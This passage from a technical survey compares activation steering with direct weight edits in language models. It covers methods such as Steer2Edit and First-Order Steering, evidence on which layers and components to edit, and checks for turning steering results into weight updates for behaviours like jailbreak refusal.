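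Much of this advantage may come from choosing components rather than from changing weights. With AUSteer, which multiplies the activations of selected units by a constant, the smaller Llama refused 77% of the jailbreaks and had a capability score of 30%. With Steer2Edit, it refused 88% and scored 28%. Multiplying a neuron's activation by a constant on every token is the same as multiplying its column of the down-projection by that constant. AUSteer could therefore also be a weight edit, so the comparison provides little evidence on whether editing weights works better than editing activations.

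By contrast, when Sun and colleagues used AlphaEdit, the fact-editing method, to write refusal activations into one layer of the same model, refusals rose only from 49.9% to 50.3%. They attribute the small increase to the method's strict protection of ordinary inputs, but changing a single layer may also have been too little.

*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2025) obtains its direction from the weights themselves. The method fine-tunes one copy of a model towards a behaviour and another towards its opposite, and subtracts one weight change from the other:

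W′ = W + s · (ΔW₊ − ΔW₋).

The number s sets the strength of the edit, as α does in steering. In tests on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, these weight edits could often control behaviour in unfamiliar situations better than activation steering could before general capabilities declined. This agrees with the results for Steer2Edit, though Steer2Edit gets its directions from activations and these edits get theirs from fine-tuning.

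### From weight edits to steering vectors

*First-Order Steering* converts in the opposite direction. It starts with a LoRA update ΔW, scales it by s, and calculates how fast a layer's output h changes as s rises from zero. To a first approximation,

h(s) ≈ h(0) + s · h′(0).

The derivative h′(0) depends on the input, so the method averages it over many prompts to get a fixed steering vector. Two errors remain.

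One is curvature, which grows with the square of s. If an update increases both the gate and the up-projection of a neuron by a fraction s, and we ignore the gate's non-linear function, their product grows by a factor of (1 + s)² = 1 + 2s + s². The linear approximation gives 1 + 2s. At s = 0.1 the factors are 1.21 and 1.2, but at s = 1 they are 4 and 3.

The other error comes from averaging, which discards the part of the edit that varies between inputs. This error is zero if the derivative is the same for all inputs. In general, *First-Order Steering* proves that the mean squared error is at most L²Q²/2, where L is the largest distance between two inputs and Q is an upper bound on how quickly the derivative changes between inputs.

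The researchers trained a separate LoRA update for each of three styles: answering with analogies, using bullet points and writing in sophisticated language. The table shows how often the model adopted each style when they added the updates to the weights, and when they converted the same updates into vectors and used those to steer every layer.

| Model | Analogies | Bullet points | Sophisticated language |
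|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 82.8% / 69.8% | 98.5% / 89.2% | 87.0% / 70.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 77.5% / 0.3% | 91.2% / 64.1% | 61.3% / 33.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 62.3% / 0.3% | 93.2% / 55.9% | 50.0% / 45.0% |

The conversion worked fairly well on Qwen but lost almost all the analogies on the other two models. An analogy has to fit the question, so the useful shift may differ between prompts, while much the same shift can produce bullet points every time. Too much total steering probably also contributed to the loss on Mistral, where steering a single layer produced analogies 17.1% of the time. The results cover only style, so they don't show whether the weights or the vectors preserved other abilities better.

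Some differences between activation and weight edits remain even when the activation shift can vary with the input. Adila and colleagues analysed small changes to a gated MLP like Llama's. Changing the activations before the MLP can imitate small changes to the gate and up-projections but not to the down-projection, while steering after the MLP can imitate all three. But if the steering acts after the MLP's output has been added to the residual stream, it can depend only on their sum. For example, a stream value of 2 plus an MLP output of 3 gives the same total as 4 plus 1, so steering makes the same change in both cases. Doubling the down-projection would instead give 8 in the first case and 6 in the second.

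Adila and colleagues trained small networks to adjust the residual stream after every layer, and came within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning on average. They warn that the match between weight edits and activation edits is local and may fail for large changes.

Very similar vectors can also have different effects. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, measured how sharply a model's behaviour curves in response to a small change in the steering vector, then removed the component with the sharpest response. The remaining vector had a cosine similarity above 0.974 with the original and had usually lost less than 3% of its length, but its curvature fell by up to a factor of 12. Steering along the sharp directions alone moved 53% to 100% of cases the wrong way. A small error in converting a vector could therefore have a large effect if it falls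 in one of these directions.

### Does tracing activations show where to edit?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that locating a stored fact with causal tracing did not help identify the best MLP layer to edit when replacing it. They compared tracing results with the success of editing the weights at each layer. For one variant of the editing task the two were related, but the layer's number still predicted success far better than the tracing result did.

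A likely explanation is that an edit in an early layer adds a vector to the residual stream that later layers still receive, so it can override a fact that the model normally retrieves elsewhere. Tracing finds activations that can restore an answer, but an edit has to be made where new weights can change the answer without affecting too much else.

Later work has used tracing without settling the question. In 2025, for example, Agrawal and Huang used it to choose layers for unlearning but did not compare them with the middle or late layers.

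Similarly, a probe's accuracy did not predict its usefulness for steering in experiments by Zhu and Khalili. Linear and quadratic probes recognised harmful requests about equally well, with accuracies of 92.9% for linear probes and 88.9% to 94.7% for quadratic ones, but the quadratic probes were somewhat better at steering towards refusal.

*Steer2Edit* provides better support for localisation, at least for choosing a type of component. Its similarity scores pointed to attention heads for refusals and truthfulness, and to MLP neurons for shortening a model's reasoning. When Sun and colleagues then edited only one type at a time, editing the heads produced most of the gains in refusals and truthfulness, and editing the neurons produced most of the reduction in reasoning length.

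Evidence about which layers to edit is mixed. The rank-one safety updates by Xue and Mirzasoleiman worked best in the middle layers, which agrees with activation studies, but in Llama-2 and Mistral, Steer2Edit placed its safety edits mainly in the later layers. Steer2Edit also can't edit the up-projections that gave Xue and Mirzasoleiman their best results, because it changes only matrices that write into the residual stream. A model might detect harmful requests in its middle layers and produce most of the refusal later, in which case both locations could work for different kinds of edit.

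### Using steering results to plan a weight update

A developer can apply a steering result to a weight edit without new fluency tests only if the edit is a bias that adds the same vectors to the same model at the same strength on every token. For any other edit, the developer can use the steering result to choose a direction and a range of layers to try, and to roughly estimate how large a shift the model can take before it degrades. Middle layers are a reasonable place to start searching for a safety update, but choosing the exact layer and matrix requires comparing the candidates directly.

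Before writing a direction into a model's weights, it helps to check whether steering with other vectors of the same length has a similar effect. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) made this comparison for vectors meant to make a model perform a particular task. In Llama, the intended vector scored 0.82 on a normalised scale of effect, while four comparison vectors scored between −0.32 and 0.09. In Qwen, the intended vector scored 0.54, but three vectors taken from other sources in the model scored 0.61 to 0.67. The steering effect in Qwen is therefore weak evidence for writing the intended vector into its weights.

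The developer can next calculate ΔW·x, the shift in the layer's output, on ordinary text and on the requests that the update should affect. The average shift can be compared with the one used in the steering experiment, and the largest shifts show whether a few tokens receive ten times the average. If the largest shifts on ordinary text exceed the strength at which steering damaged fluency, the update needs a smaller norm or a different input direction. Small shifts are a good sign but not sufficient, because later layers may amplify them.

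The edited model needs new tests of limits on strength, over-refusal rates, reasoning and coding scores, and any benefit from steering only some tokens or from safeguards such as clamping. The tests should use the weights in the format that users will run, because saving the model in bfloat16 could largely erase a small edit. For example, a rank-one change with a norm of 0.4, spread evenly over a Llama-3-8B down-projection matrix, alters each weight by about 0.00005.
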